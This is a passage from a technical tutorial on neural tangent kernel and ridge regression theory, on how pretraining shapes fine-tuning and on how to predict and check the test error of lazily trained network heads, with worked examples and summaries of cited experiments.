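More feature learning in pretraining can increase the error on the new task. If γ₁ goes to infinity, the features collapse onto the source direction and the error is 1 − ρ² = 0.36, however many labels the new task has. With ν = 0.9, the moderately stretched kernel reaches an error of 0.05. When pretraining data are limited, the features pick up noise from the source examples, and frozen features can do worse than no pretraining.

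Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, ask which starting weights lead to fixed features. They analyse diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own small two-layer path to the output. Before fine-tuning they reset the network's function to zero, keep the pretrained first layer and set the output weights to a common size γ. Among all solutions that fit the new labels, training selects the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty for coordinate d depends on

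√k_d = 2c(1 + b)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ²

Here β_d is the pretrained coefficient and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The balance b runs from −1, where the output layer dominated before pretraining, to 1, where the first layer did. The penalty is quadratic when √k_d is large, as in lazy training, and close to an absolute value when √k_d is small, which favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients.

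The resulting regimes are:

| Scales | Does fine-tuning learn features? | Does pretraining influence the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| b near −1, small γ | Yes | No |
| Small c, b near 1, small γ | No | Yes |
| Large c or large γ | No | No |
| Small c, intermediate b, small γ | Partly | Partly |

Features stay fixed in the second and third rows, but the network uses them only in the second. With c = 0.001, b = 0 and γ = 0, a new task that needs a coefficient of 3.16 incurs a penalty of 0.74 if pretraining found a coefficient of that size and 11.2 if it found none, so the network is strongly biased toward reusing what it learned in pretraining. With γ = 10, the two penalties are 0.047 and 0.050, and the bias almost disappears. The large random head in the earlier table fails for the same reason.

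Anguita and colleagues tested the same scales on a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with fifty random splits. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved generalisation, and a larger overall scale harmed it. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate numbers of examples. The ordering of individual settings was not always consistent. The theory does not cover residual connections or batch normalisation.

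Fine-tuning usually keeps the pretrained function instead of resetting it to zero. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this case in the limit where the two layers are almost balanced. In that limit, fine-tuning reuses information about which coordinates matter and the signs of their coefficients, but not their sizes. A coordinate whose pretrained coefficient has the right sign has no penalty, and a new coordinate has the usual absolute-value penalty.

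Suppose s of the d coordinates matter for the new task and pretraining has missed m of them. If pretraining has marked no irrelevant coordinates and got all the signs right, about s + m log d noiseless examples are enough. For d = 768, s = 50 and m = 5 this is 83, compared with about 137 for the standard rate s log(d/s) without pretraining, ignoring constants in both. With noisy labels and enough examples, training finds the missing coordinates before it adds irrelevant ones, so the advantage depends on stopping training in time.

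## Predicting test error with linear theory

If a model is linear in its trained weights, its error on new photographs can be predicted from the spectrum of its features, the target and the number of labels. This holds for a linear head on φ(x), and approximately for a lazy MLP head or a lazily fine-tuned network, with the gradient features in place of φ(x).

### Bias and variance of ridge regression

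Suppose that a rating equals β · φ(x) plus noise of variance τ², and that the features have mean zero. Let sᵢ be the variance of the features along their i-th principal direction, and βᵢ the target's coefficient along it. Ridge regression on n labels minimises the summed squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Misiakiewicz and Montanari express its test error through an effective penalty λ*, the positive solution of

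λ/λ* + Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*) = n

Each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if the head fits direction i almost fully. With D = Σᵢ (sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*))², the test error is τ² plus these two terms:

bias = Σᵢ sᵢβᵢ² (λ*/(sᵢ + λ*))² / (1 − D/n)
variance = τ² D/(n − D)

The product sᵢβᵢ² is the variance in the ratings that direction i explains, and the squared factor next to it is the fraction of that variance that the head misses. Any part of the target that is not linear in the features counts as noise and adds to τ².

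A linear head with 768 features, 2,000 labels and no penalty has λ* = 0. Its bias is zero, D is 768, and its variance is (768/1,232)τ² ≈ 0.62τ². With only 800 labels, the variance would be 24τ² because the number of labels is close to the number of features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that a well-chosen penalty removes this peak in variance. If there are more features than labels, as in a lazy MLP head, λ* is positive even when λ is zero, so the surplus features act as a penalty.

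The error also depends on how the target lines up with the principal directions. Suppose that direction i has variance 1/i, that λ is about 18, and that n is 2,000. Then λ* is 0.010, D is about 88, and the variance is 0.046τ². If the learnable part of the ratings has variance 1 and lies along a single direction, the bias is:

| Direction that the ratings depend on | Feature variance along it | Bias |
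|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

The features, the penalty and the number of labels are the same in every row, so any formula that uses only the spectrum gives the same predicted test error for all of them.

### Generalised cross-validation

The formulas require β and the true variances, which nobody knows in practice. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, uses only the labelled examples:

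GCV = (mean squared training error) / [ (1/n) Σᵢ λ/(λ + ρᵢ) ]²

Here ρ₁, …, ρₙ are the eigenvalues of the kernel table K. The quantity in square brackets is 1 if the head fits nothing and falls towards 0 as the head fits the labels more closely, so the estimate corrects the training error for overfitting.

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) derives the formula from random matrix theory. Under its assumptions, the quantity in brackets is close to λ/(nλ*), and dividing the training error by the square of this quantity gives the test error. For the features with variances 1/i, the quantity is 0.89, so the test error should be about 1.26 times the training error. For the linear head without a penalty, it is 1 − 768/2,000 = 0.616, so the test error should be about 2.6 times the training error.

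A lazy MLP head without a penalty fits every label, so both the numerator and the denominator of the formula are zero. Cancelling λ avoids the problem:

GCV = n yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / [tr (K + λI)⁻¹]²

This version works at λ = 0 as long as K is invertible. If the head's initial output is nonzero, y is the labels minus that output.

GCV estimates squared error, not classification accuracy, and assumes that new photographs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Wei and colleagues' error bound shrinks roughly like 1/√n but grows like 1/λ, so it guarantees little when the penalty λ is very small.

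### How well the estimate works on real networks

Wei and colleagues tested GCV on tangent kernels of five residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, four pretrained on ImageNet and one with random weights. They ran kernel regression on five image datasets, with many combinations of dataset size and penalty, and compared each GCV estimate with the actual test error. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the actual error, in both relative and absolute terms. The estimates were least accurate for small penalties.

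The table compares GCV with two alternatives. One uses the eigenvalues and two constants. Wei and colleagues fitted the constants to the observed test errors, which gives this method an advantage. The other uses the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n, as many theoretical bounds do. Each entry is the correlation between a method's predictions and the actual test error.

| Dataset and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Weight length |
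|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

On every dataset, the fitted weights get longer as the number of labels grows, while the test error falls. A bound based on the length of the weights therefore wrongly predicts that more data will increase test error.

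The same theory explains why pretraining helps. Wei and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues fall like i^(−1−γ) and the squared target coefficients like i^(−δ). The error of well-tuned ridge regression on n labels then falls like n^(−(γ+δ)). For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pretraining lowered γ from 0.535 to 0.270, so the pretrained features spread over more directions. It also raised δ from −0.468 to −0.089, so the target lined up better with the leading directions, and this outweighed the slower eigenvalue decay. The measured error fell like n^(−0.162) with the pretrained kernel and like n^(−0.059) with the random one. Doubling the number of labels cuts the error by about 11% with pretraining and 4% without it.

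These tests concern regression on a fixed kernel, so they show that linear theory predicts the error of the linear model, but not that it predicts the error of a trained network.

### How many features a linear probe should keep

A linear probe can use all 768 features or only their leading principal components. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate how this choice affects test error. Their model computes the top m components from unlabelled examples, then fits an unpenalised linear regression on separate labelled examples. The features have equal variance in all directions except one, which has more.

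If we drop components, the model can't fit the part of the target that depends on them. If that part correlates with the remaining components, dropping it also biases their coefficients. Keeping m components adds variance in proportion to m/(n − m) when m is below the number of labels n. The variance is largest near m = n, so keeping 500 of the 768 components would be a bad idea with 500 labels.

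If pretraining data are unlimited and the high-variance direction is the same in both stages, the rule for n > d is simple. Keeping all d features is the best choice, at least locally, if

(variance of the ratings that the other directions explain) / τ² > d/(n − d)

For 768 features and 2,000 labels, the threshold is 0.62, so the probe does better with fewer components if the 767 directions other than the leading one explain less than 0.62 times the noise variance. Stronger compression helps more when the ratings are noisier or the target lies mostly along the leading direction. It helps less when there are few unlabelled examples, because the estimated components are unreliable.

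Njaradi and colleagues checked the pattern on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. With 2,000 labelled film reviews from SST-2, probes on later checkpoints did best with fewer components. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept improving as the number of components grew. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again, which they attribute to weak alignment between the task and the leading components. Adding errors to the training labels lowered the best number across nine language tasks and two model sizes, as the theory predicts. The Pythia results support the direction of these effects, but the threshold of 0.62 comes from a much simpler feature distribution.

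A tuned ridge penalty is an alternative to dropping components, since it shrinks low-variance directions gradually. GCV can choose the penalty without a validation set. Njaradi and colleagues also extend their formulas to ridge regression.

### Wider and deeper heads

The infinite-width kernel predicts a lazy head's test error more accurately as the head gets wider. For isotropic features and a head with m neurons that trains only its linearised hidden weights, Misiakiewicz and Montanari bound the difference in test error between the head and the infinite-width kernel. With n labels and d features, the bound is of order √(n/(md)) times the total variance of the labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 2,000 labels and 786,432 hidden weights, √(n/(md)) is about 0.05. The bound depends on the ratio of weights to labels, so a head with fewer neurons than labels can still be close to the infinite-width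 prediction.

For heads that train only their output weights, Kim calculates the next correction, which shrinks in proportion to one over the width. The correction to the training error depends only on how the kernel table of the labelled examples varies between random seeds. The correction to the test error also depends on how those variations correlate with the kernel values for new examples, so the table alone is not enough to calculate it. GCV on the head's actual starting kernel needs no average over seeds, which is especially useful for deep, narrow heads because their kernels vary a lot between seeds.

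These predictions don't cover a head whose hidden layers learn. Under the maximal update rule, a head's kernel can change during training at any width, and it often rotates more in deep heads than in shallow ones. GCV on the starting kernel still estimates the error of kernel regression, but the trained head is no longer close to that regression.

### A target that depends on one direction

A fixed kernel gives each pattern an eigenvalue that does not depend on the labels. Training cannot raise the eigenvalues of patterns along a useful direction, so the kernel cannot learn to favor that direction. A head that learns features can, because training can turn its neurons towards that direction.

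Misiakiewicz and Montanari study targets of the form g(w · x), where w is an unknown unit vector and the inputs x are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d. With fewer than about dᵏ⁺¹ examples, kernel regression misses the part of g above degree k, as it does for any target on isotropic features. The size of the missed part is the sum of the squared coefficients of g on the Hermite polynomials (a standard set of uncorrelated polynomials) of degree above k. Unless g is a polynomial, this sum is positive for every k.

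Take g(t) = 2Φ(3t) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a steep S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, mostly between t = −1 and t = 1. A linear function explains 80.4% of its variance, cubic patterns explain 10.9% and fifth-degree patterns 4.0%. Even degrees explain nothing, because g changes sign with t. For d = 768 and a kernel with terms of every degree, the theory gives:

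| Number of labels | Share of the variance that a fixed kernel misses |
|---|---|
| Well above 768 but well below 76 million | 19.6% |
| Well above 76 million but well below 2 trillion | 8.8% |
| Well above 2 trillion, before it learns degree 7 | 4.8% |

A single trained neuron with g as its activation learns the same target from about d log d examples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite a proof that, with at least C d log d examples, the training loss has only one minimum and gradient descent reaches it. The error at that minimum is at most of order √(d log n/n). For d = 768, d log d is about 5,100, far below 76 million. The constant C is unknown, so the theorem does not guarantee success with 2,000 labels.

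The comparison favours the neuron because its activation has exactly the right shape, while a real head has to learn the shape as well as the direction. Still, the number of unknowns stays small even for several directions. A fourth-degree polynomial of three directions in 768 dimensions has about 2,300 coefficients and direction entries, while a fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴/24, or 14 billion, examples to learn a general pattern of that degree. Having few unknowns does not prove that gradient descent can find them, and gradient descent learns some targets of this kind slowly.

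One neuron learns the target, but a very wide network in the NTK parameterisation behaves like a fixed kernel and cannot learn it from any polynomial number of examples. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that these results seem to imply that adding neurons makes a network worse. The cause is the parameterisation, because a wide network with multiplier 1/m does not have this limitation.

These numbers apply to isotropic features. If pretraining has already given the useful direction high variance, the fixed kernel gives nonlinear functions of that direction larger eigenvalues and needs far fewer labels to learn them.

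### The 2019 experiment on lazy image classifiers

In 2019, Chizat and colleagues used lazy image classifiers to test whether fixed-kernel theory could explain the success of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They widened VGG-11 to eight times its usual width and ResNet-18 to seven times. The table compares these networks with the same architectures trained normally and with two earlier methods that use fixed features.

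| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, trained normally | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, trained normally | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Features based on the scattering transform | not given | 82.3% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |

The gap of 28 to 34 points can't be read simply as the value of feature learning, because the linearised networks also failed to fit their training images, although they had far more weights than labels. Chizat and colleagues traced this failure to an ill-conditioned tangent kernel. In a VGG-11 of ordinary width, the largest 0.2% of the eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell roughly like 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The largest eigenvalues limit the step size, so gradient descent fits the patterns with smaller eigenvalues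 very slowly. Random pixels gave a similar spectrum, which suggests that the architecture, rather than the photographs, caused the problem.

The test accuracies therefore describe linear models whose training stopped long before they fitted the data. Exact kernel regression on the same features could have given a different result. Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearised convolutional network by Arora and colleagues whose architecture avoids the ill-conditioning. It reached 77.4% without data augmentation, still well below 89.7%, so poor conditioning probably explains only part of the gap.

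### Later comparisons with fixed kernels

Fixed kernels do much better when they come from pretrained weights. Wei and colleagues compared fine-tuning, regression on the pretrained tangent kernel, and linear regression on the last layer's activations. The table shows the test classification errors and what share of the gap between the last-layer model and fine-tuning the tangent kernel closed.

| Dataset and network | Last layer | Fixed tangent kernel | Fine-tuning | Share of the gap closed |
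|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 83% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 66% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 67% |

Wei and colleagues solved the kernel regression directly, which avoids the slow convergence of the 2019 experiment. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning in these cases came from using gradient features from the whole network and did not require those features to change. Fine-tuning still did better on all four datasets.

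In other experiments the fixed kernel matched or beat the trained network. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime. In the few-shot experiments of Malladi and colleagues, kernel regression came within half a point of fine-tuning on SST-2. Lauditi and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. Feature learning gave lower test loss with many examples, but the fixed kernel did better in a narrow range of small training set sizes, where the feature-learning network overfitted. Such overfitting is a serious possibility for a head with 2,000 labels.

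### Kernels that adapt to the labels

If the hidden layers learn, the kernel at the end of training can replace the starting kernel. For a ReLU head with weight decay, a short calculation shows why. Suppose that training minimises half the summed squared error plus ½λ‖θ‖² and reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Then

λθ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)

In a head with q layers of weights and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^q. It follows that θ · ∇f(x) = q f(x). Taking the inner product of the first equation with ∇f(x) gives

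qλ f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where K is the tangent kernel at the final weights. Solving for the predictions gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + qλI)⁻¹ y

This is kernel ridge regression with penalty qλ. If λ is zero, the equation no longer determines f(x), and the random starting weights keep affecting the predictions.

The calculation requires the final kernel, which is normally available only after training the head. Lauditi and colleagues derive equations for that kernel at infinite width. The equations describe a typical neuron's inputs and gradients throughout training, and can be solved by sampling many such neurons. Lauditi and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version for training with added noise, where the kernel is the similarity between activations in the last hidden layer. Solving an optimisation problem over the kernels of all layers gives this kernel.

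For depth, the theory predicts an effect that the starting kernel lacks. Lauditi and colleagues solve the Bayesian version exactly for deep networks without activation functions whose labelled examples are all orthogonal. In such a network, the starting kernel is the same at every depth. Training enlarges the kernel of each hidden layer only along the label vector y. If y has length 1 and the added noise is negligible, the size of layer ℓ's kernel along y is

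c_ℓ = (1 + γ₀²/c_L)^ℓ,  ℓ = 1, …, L

where L is the number of hidden layers and γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. Before training, this size is 1 in every layer. For γ₀ = 1, the last layer reaches 1.6 in a network with one hidden layer, 2.1 with two and 4.7 with eight. In the network with eight hidden layers, the first reaches only 1.2 and the fourth 2.2, so most of the adaptation happens near the output. If γ₀ is zero, all these values stay at 1.

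A five-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images showed the same order. As γ₀ increased, the last layer's kernel aligned with the labels first, followed by those of earlier layers. The theory's kernels matched the trained network's, but Lauditi and colleagues started their solver from slightly perturbed versions of the trained network's kernels. The match shows that these kernels solve the theory's equations, but not that the theory can predict them from the data alone.

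The theory predicts that if γ₀ stays fixed as a head gets wider, its kernel and predictions converge to a limit that depends on the labels, and the kernel does not return to its starting value. The inputs to the neurons also stop being normally distributed, whereas in fixed-kernel theory they stay normal. Lauditi and colleagues found good agreement with this limit in networks of about 1,000 to 5,000 neurons per layer.

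The adapted kernel is harder to use for predicting test error, because GCV assumes that the kernel does not depend on the labels. If feature learning turns the kernel table into a large multiple of yyᵀ, kernel regression fits the labels almost perfectly with a single pattern, and GCV gives an error estimate near zero. This would happen even if the labels were random and no head could predict new ones. A GCV estimate based on the final kernel can therefore be far too low, and measuring the true error requires photographs that played no part in training.

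## Checking a particular head

Linear theory predicts test error only for a head that stays close to a linear model, and the earlier estimates could not settle whether the 1,024-neuron head does. Six checks can settle this for a particular head. The first determines whether the head is lazy, and the last determines whether it behaves like a linear head on φ(x). The four in between show why the head behaves as it does and whether that would change under different settings.

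Most of these checks compare one model's predictions with another's, which requires no labels. One can therefore train the models on all 2,000 rated photographs and compare them on several thousand unrated ones from the same source. Each run takes little compute if the features are already on disk. Training the head in the running example for 8,200 full-batch steps takes about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications, or half a minute on a processor that does 10¹² per second.

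### 1. Train a linearised copy

The linearised copy trains only the weight changes Δθ in f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δθ. A Jacobian-vector product computes the second term in one forward sweep, without forming the 787,456 gradient entries explicitly. A vector-Jacobian product, which is ordinary backpropagation, then gives the update for Δθ. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022) estimate in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* that each product takes about as much compute as a forward pass.

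Lee and colleagues trained linearised copies this way, with mini-batches and momentum, and note that weight decay and data augmentation can be used too. The head and its copy need the same starting weights, batch order, step size, penalty and number of steps. With squared loss and full batches, the copy doesn't need to be trained, because the closed form with (I − ηK)ᵏ gives its predictions after k steps.

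A useful measure of disagreement on the unrated photographs is

gap = √(mean of (f − f_lin)²) / √(mean of (f − f₀)²)

where f is the trained head, f_lin the trained copy and f₀ their common starting output. A gap of 0.1 means that the two models differ by a tenth of what training changed. There is no agreed threshold, but the numerator has a direct meaning. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square errors of the head and the copy differ by at most that amount. Someone who needs to predict the error to within 0.05 of a rating point can therefore accept a numerator of 0.05.

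Equal test errors do not establish that a head is lazy, because two models that each have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 can have a root-mean-square difference of up to 1 between their predictions. Equal training losses are even weaker evidence, since any head with enough weights can fit 2,000 ratings.

The gap should be recorded at several points in training. All networks follow their linearised models at first, and according to *Position* (2026), agreement should improve with width and fade as the features move. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) found a rapid transition within the first few epochs of standard training, so most of the measurements should be taken then. With cross-entropy, late measurements matter too, because Lee and colleagues found that the error became much worse late in training if the two models had already separated before the logits began to grow steadily.

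If the step size is above the stability limit 2/λ_max, the copy may diverge while the head trains normally. In that case, the head is not lazy at that step size, regardless of the other checks' results.

Another test avoids a second training run by putting the head's final weights into the linearised formula, as Malladi and colleagues did for language models. It measures the formula's error at those weights, which can differ from the gap between the head and a separately trained linearised copy. In the one-weight example with α = 1,000, this test gives a difference of 0.020, while a separately trained copy gives 0.027. With α = 10, the differences are 0.64 and 0.37.

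### 2. Measure the tangent kernel before and after training

The second check is to compute the kernel table on a fixed set of photographs at the start and end of training, and then calculate the kernel rotation R and the relative change Δ from the two tables. Matveev and colleagues used 256 images, with equal numbers from each class. For ratings, the photographs should cover the whole range of scores.

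A large Δ with a small R means that training has mostly rescaled the kernel, which affects training speed more than predictions. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) found that the relative change grew rapidly with width in convolutional networks. Almost all of that change was rescaling, and the correlation between the old and new kernel entries stayed high, so the growth was weaker evidence against the theory than it first appeared.

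A small R can be misleading when all feature vectors share a large common component. Suppose 256 photographs have pairwise cosines of 0.5, so that the table has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 elsewhere. The pattern that gives every photograph the same value accounts for 99.5% of the table's squared size. If training raises the eigenvalue along the pattern of ratings from 1.06 to 11.06, the head would learn that pattern ten times faster, yet R is below 0.001. Centring both tables, by subtracting each row's and column's mean and adding back the overall mean, raises R to 0.13. It is best to report both values.

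The probing set can also be too small. Similarity between examples of the same class tends to rise when a network learns features, and a small set contains few such pairs. Goldblum and colleagues used 25 random CIFAR-10 images, which contain only about 30 same-class pairs, while 256 images contain more than 3,000. A small set can also overstate the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, which is never lower on a subset of the examples than on the full set.

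Set size may explain a disagreement between two papers. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the kernels of some networks kept changing until epoch 150, contrary to what *Deep learning versus kernel learning* had reported. They point out that the earlier work used 500 images and theirs used 50,000, though they also used an approximate kernel.

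### What the kernel costs to compute

The direct way to compute the kernel, Jacobian contraction, computes every gradient and takes the dot product of every pair. For N inputs, O outputs and P weights, the dot products take N²O²P operations. A second method computes each kernel entry as a Jacobian-vector product applied to a vector-Jacobian product, and needs about N²O forward passes. For a fully connected head with one output, the second method doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

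Novak and colleagues' third method, structured derivatives, exploits the form of each layer. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the signal entering the layer and the error signal coming back to it. The layer's contribution to the kernel for two photographs is therefore

(inner product of the incoming signals) × (inner product of the returning signals)

For the running head this reproduces the formula for K_m, with the trained weights in place of the starting ones for the second measurement. It replaces a sum over 787,456 weights with three inner products, of lengths 768, 1,024 and 1,024. In single precision the costs are roughly:

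| Method | Multiplications, 256 photographs | Memory | Multiplications, 2,000 photographs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.8 GB | 3 × 10¹² | 6.3 GB |
| Layer-by-layer inner products | 4 × 10⁸ | 3 MB | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 40 MB |

Even the full table for 2,000 photographs takes about a second on a laptop with the layer-by-layer method. For 256 photographs, the direct method is also fast enough. The PyTorch tutorial *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023) has code for the direct and vector-product methods. The open-source package Neural Tangents includes the structured method and can automatically choose the method that needs the least computation.

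The table's size grows with the square of the number of outputs, O. With ten classes and 2,000 photographs, it has 20,000 rows and takes 3.2 GB in double precision. Mohamadi and colleagues add up the class scores, divide by √O, and use the gradient of that single number, which gives one kernel value per pair of inputs instead of O². For all of CIFAR-10, this cuts the memory from 1.8 TB to 18 GB. They prove that, at the start of training, the relative error shrinks like one over the square root of the network's width.

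The approximation is better suited to kernel regression than to measuring rotation. In their experiments, the approximate and exact kernels drifted apart during training, although regressions on the two gave almost the same predictions after 50 epochs. With softmax cross-entropy, the gradients of the loss with respect to the class outputs sum to zero for every example, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' output weights. The approximate kernel therefore misses the growth of the individual output weights, which may be the main change in the exact kernel. For a ten-class head, the exact kernel on 256 photographs takes only 52 MB, so there is no reason to approximate it.

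If the extractor trains as well, the vector-product method needs much more computation than Jacobian contraction. ViT-B/16 applies most of its weights 197 times per image, so a forward pass takes far more than one multiplication per weight. For 256 photographs and one output, Jacobian contraction takes roughly 2 × 10¹³ multiplications and the vector-product method more than 10¹⁵. All the gradients together would fill almost 90 GB, but one can process them layer by layer and keep only the running sum of the kernel.

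### 3. Count the units that keep their state

Chizat and colleagues define the stability of activations for a ReLU layer as the share of unit-example pairs in which the unit's input has the same sign before and after training. They measured it on test images and averaged it over layers. Measuring it for the running head requires storing 1,024 on/off states per photograph before training and comparing them with the states after training.

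The scale runs from 50% to 100% because a unit with new random weights would still agree with its old state half of the time. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a unit whose weight vector turns by an angle φ changes state on a fraction φ/π of them. A stability of 99% corresponds to a turn of about 2 degrees, and 90% to 18 degrees.

If the relevant kernel eigenvalues are near 1.06, the head in the running example must move its weights a distance of about 43 to fit 2,000 ratings. That is 5% of the length of its starting weight vector, a turn of nearly 3 degrees, so a lazy run should keep about 98% of the units' states. If it kept only 85%, the units would have turned much further than a lazy fit requires.

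High stability is necessary but not sufficient for a ReLU head to be lazy in all its weights, because units can keep their on/off states while their input and output weights both grow, and the output depends on the product of the two. Smooth activations such as tanh have no clear on/off states, so the kernel is the better measure for them.

### 4. Sweep the output scale

Raising α makes any smooth head lazier if its starting output is zero, so it should not change the predictions of a head that is already lazy. One can check a head by training α(f − f₀) for increasing α, with the loss on the ratings divided by α², and comparing the predictions on the unrated photographs.

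Chizat and colleagues did this with a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, for α from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy dropped as α grew and then levelled off, so the ordinary network at α = 1 was far from its linearised version. The running head is lazy if its predictions at α = 1 match those on the plateau. Geiger and colleagues placed the plateau at √m α of about 1,000, so α = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 should cover the range for 1,024 neurons. Predictions on the plateau should also match those of the copy from the first check. If they don't, the code probably has an error or uses too little numerical precision.

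Three details can spoil the sweep:

- Single precision drops changes smaller than about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to a weight near 1. Over 8,200 steps, the running head's average update per weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁶/α, so at α = 100 rounding already interferes. Double precision avoids this.
- Adam ignores the scale of the loss, so dividing the loss by α² has almost no effect on it. Dividing Adam's step size by α does the job.
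- A penalty on the distance from the starting weights should stay as it is. Only the loss on the ratings needs dividing by α².

### 5. Sweep width and depth

The fifth check repeats the first at several widths under one parameterisation. If the gap falls steadily as the head widens, the head is approaching the kernel limit. If the gap stays level, as it should under the maximal update rule, widening won't make linear theory accurate. If the gap rises with width, the step size is usually the cause.

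For example, in *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) trained networks with four hidden layers and a smooth activation to tell threes from eights in MNIST, using full-batch gradient descent, squared loss and He initialisation. They tracked the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on 100 fixed images.

| Neurons per layer | Step size | Distance the weights moved | Fall in the smallest eigenvalue | Final training loss |
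|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 3% | 0.066 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.174 | 22% | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.870 | 83% | 0.065 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.158 | 26% | 0.053 |

The widest network, with 1,024 neurons, left the lazy regime at the step size that had worked for the others, and returned when Aich and colleagues halved the step size. The kernel's eigenvalues grow with width under the standard rule, and the step size had not been reduced to match. The 1,024-neuron network had almost the same final training loss as the 128-neuron network that stayed in the regime, so comparing training losses would not have revealed the difference. The table comes from a single random seed.

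To keep the comparison fair, one can set the step size to 1/λ_max separately for each starting head, as Matveev and colleagues do. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also treats the regime as a joint result of initialisation scale, learning rate and width, so a sweep that lets two of them vary can't show which one caused the regime.

To test the effect of depth, it helps to vary the number of layers at a fixed width, then vary both at a fixed depth-to-width ratio. In Matveev and colleagues' MLPs, the rotation curves for different widths nearly coincided when plotted against this ratio, at least for critical and chaotic starting weights. If a head follows the same pattern, it can be tested at a small size before a large one is trained. This shortcut is risky for residual heads with batch normalisation. Goldblum and colleagues found that in wide residual networks the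 kernel changed more as the width grew, and this reversal of the usual trend depended on having both skip connections and batch normalisation.

### 6. Compare with a tuned linear head

The last check is to fit a ridge regression on φ(x), with a constant term and a penalty chosen by GCV or cross-validation, and compute the gap again with the linear head's predictions in place of f_lin. The penalty needs tuning because the MLP head has an implicit ridge penalty.

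Even a large gap can mean only that the two heads use different penalties. A direct test of whether the MLP head is linear in φ(x) is to fit a linear function of φ(x) to its predictions on 5,000 unrated photographs, then measure how much of the variance in its predictions on other photographs the fit leaves unexplained. If that fraction is close to zero, the head is nearly linear in φ(x) for photographs of this kind, and ridge regression with a different penalty may reproduce it.

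Two MLP heads trained from different random seeds will disagree somewhat, so neither gap to the linear head is evidence of a nonlinear pattern unless it is larger than this disagreement. Training with three to five seeds gives a rough estimate of the disagreement. For wide classifiers, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* describes how to estimate it without training each head, by drawing random starting outputs and computing the trained predictions from them.

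### What the results mean

The first and last checks give four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Matches its linearised copy? | Matches the linear head? | Theory that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy and linear in φ(x) | Yes | Yes | Ridge regression on the 768 features, with its bias and variance formulas and GCV |
| Lazy but not linear in φ(x) | Yes | No | Kernel regression and GCV with the starting tangent kernel |
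| Not lazy, yet matches the linear head | No | Yes | Ridge theory for predictions on similar photographs, but not the starting tangent kernel or its training speeds |
| Neither | No | No | No fixed-kernel formula; use held-out ratings for the error and feature-learning theory for trends with width |

In the first case, the linear head is the better choice in practice because it gives the same predictions with 768 weights. The GCV estimate must use the linear head's training error, since the MLP head may fit the ratings exactly.

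In the second case, the kernel formulas need the head's actual starting weights and its starting output f₀.

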